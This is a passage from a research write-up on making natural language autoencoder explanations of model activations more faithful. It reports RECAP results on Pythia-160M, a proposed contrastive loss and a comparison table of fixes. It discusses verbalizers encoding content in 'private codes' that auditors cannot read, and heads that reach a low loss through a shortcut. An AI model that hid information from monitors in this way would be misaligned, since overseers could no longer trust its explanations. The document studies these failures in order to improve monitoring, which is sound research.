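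The story about Mia now produced the correct "forest" and "compass" instead of "market" and "mirror". The explanation still included an invented ending, but flipping that detail did not change the reconstruction.

#### Results on Pythia-160M

For ordinary text, Dingeto continued pretraining Pythia-160M. The heads had to predict which of 64 common content words had appeared in the last 64 tokens and which of them, if any, was eight tokens back. New probes detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The loss rose by 0.010 nats (about 1% in perplexity), which was within measurement uncertainty. With 512 words, the words were just as readable, but the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats (15 to 22% in perplexity).

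When the chosen facts are rare, the head can get a low loss without reading anything from the activation. For a word that occurs in 1% of windows, always predicting a probability of 1% gives a loss of just 0.056 nats. With 512 words, an unweighted loss led to this kind of shortcut, and new probes found nothing readable. Giving more weight to the windows that contained each word solved the problem.

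The explanations improved much less than the probes. Of the words a new verbalizer stated, 44% were correct, up from 6%, and it mentioned 29% of the words that were present, up from 7%. The share of grounded words still exceeded the share of true ones by 33 percentage points, down from 42, so private codes may have remained. A probe with the same recall had a precision of about 80%, and a larger verbalizer and a direct reward for truth didn't close the gap. A probe therefore works better for reading content chosen in advance, and it can also check the verbalizer's text. It ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

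#### Costs and limits

Most of the gain in readability disappeared after 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without the heads. Applying the head's loss on every tenth step preserved much of it, so a developer would have to keep using RECAP in later stages of training.

RECAP covers only content chosen beforehand. On Pythia-160M, words outside the chosen list remained as hard to read as before, but in the artificial stories, choosing only some facts made the others harder to read. Someone also has to label the content during training, which is easy for words in a text but not for intentions or suspicions. Replacing the relevant activations hardly changed what the model did, so RECAP can show that a model stores a fact without showing that the model uses it.

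### Comparing an explanation with rivals

Since the reconstruction reward never compares competing explanations of an activation, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes adding a contrastive loss. If $c_0$ is a true account of the activation $h$ and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are false rivals, one version would be

$$\max\Big(0,\;\gamma-\cos(\hat h(c_0),h)+\max_k\cos(\hat h(c_k),h)\Big).$$

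The loss is zero only when the true account's reconstruction is closer to the activation than every rival's by at least the margin $\gamma$. In the line-up test, changing one claim lowered the cosine by only about 0.0004. A margin of 0.05 would require the rival's error to reach about 28.7 degrees, so the reconstructor would have to become far more sensitive to single claims.

The line-up test treats the verbalizer's own explanation as true, but doing this in training could strengthen private codes. If the verbalizer wrote "market" for a forest, a rival explanation of "forest" would count as false, and the loss would push the rival's reconstruction away from the activation. The true explanations used in training therefore have to come from a trusted source or a judge.

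Comparing activations instead of explanations would avoid the need for labels. The explanation of the activation for "Alice lent Bob a book" would have to fit that activation better than the one for "Bob lent Alice a book". This would reward the verbalizer for conveying who lent the book, but it would equally reward any private symbol that distinguished the two activations.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* leaves the contrastive loss for future work, and nobody seems to have trained an NLA against competing explanations of the same activation. The closest precedent is the contrastive reward in AlexWortega's small reproduction, but its explanations still had nearly identical openings. In an encouraging preliminary result, a small classifier on the frozen reconstructor's output separated original explanations from altered ones with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.53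 for cosine similarity. But the alterations were cosmetic, so the classifier may have learned to recognise rewording rather than false claims.

### What each fix requires

| Fix | Requirement | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the final phase | Source texts and a capable judge | More accurate claims about the source | Vague text if used throughout |
| More layers as input | Activations from those layers | Better recovery of some secret words | No reward for much of the added information |
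| Groundedness reward | Repeated runs of the reconstructor | No improvement in the independent audit | Can favour private codes |
| Flow-NLA | Activations only, after the warm start | Fewer unsupported claims than standard training | Most claims still unsupported |
| RECAP | Labelled facts and control of the target's training | Chosen facts readable by probes, and partly by the verbalizer | Needs upkeep and covers only chosen content |
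| Contrastive loss over accounts | Verified true accounts and false rivals | Untested | Can entrench errors if the labels are wrong |

If a model is already trained and its source texts are available, the easiest fix to add is a short training phase with a judge. The judge scores all explanations of an activation together, so 50 steps with 256 activations each take 12,800 judgements. Without a reliable judge, Flow-NLA is the better-supported choice, though it requires a different reconstructor and a new training run. The judge could also be added at the end of a Flow-NLA run, but there are no reported results for this.

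RECAP is an option only for whoever trains the target, and it makes most sense for a fixed list of facts that auditors will check repeatedly. An outside auditor who trained the target further to add RECAP would be explaining a modified model, and would still have to show that the findings applied to the original.
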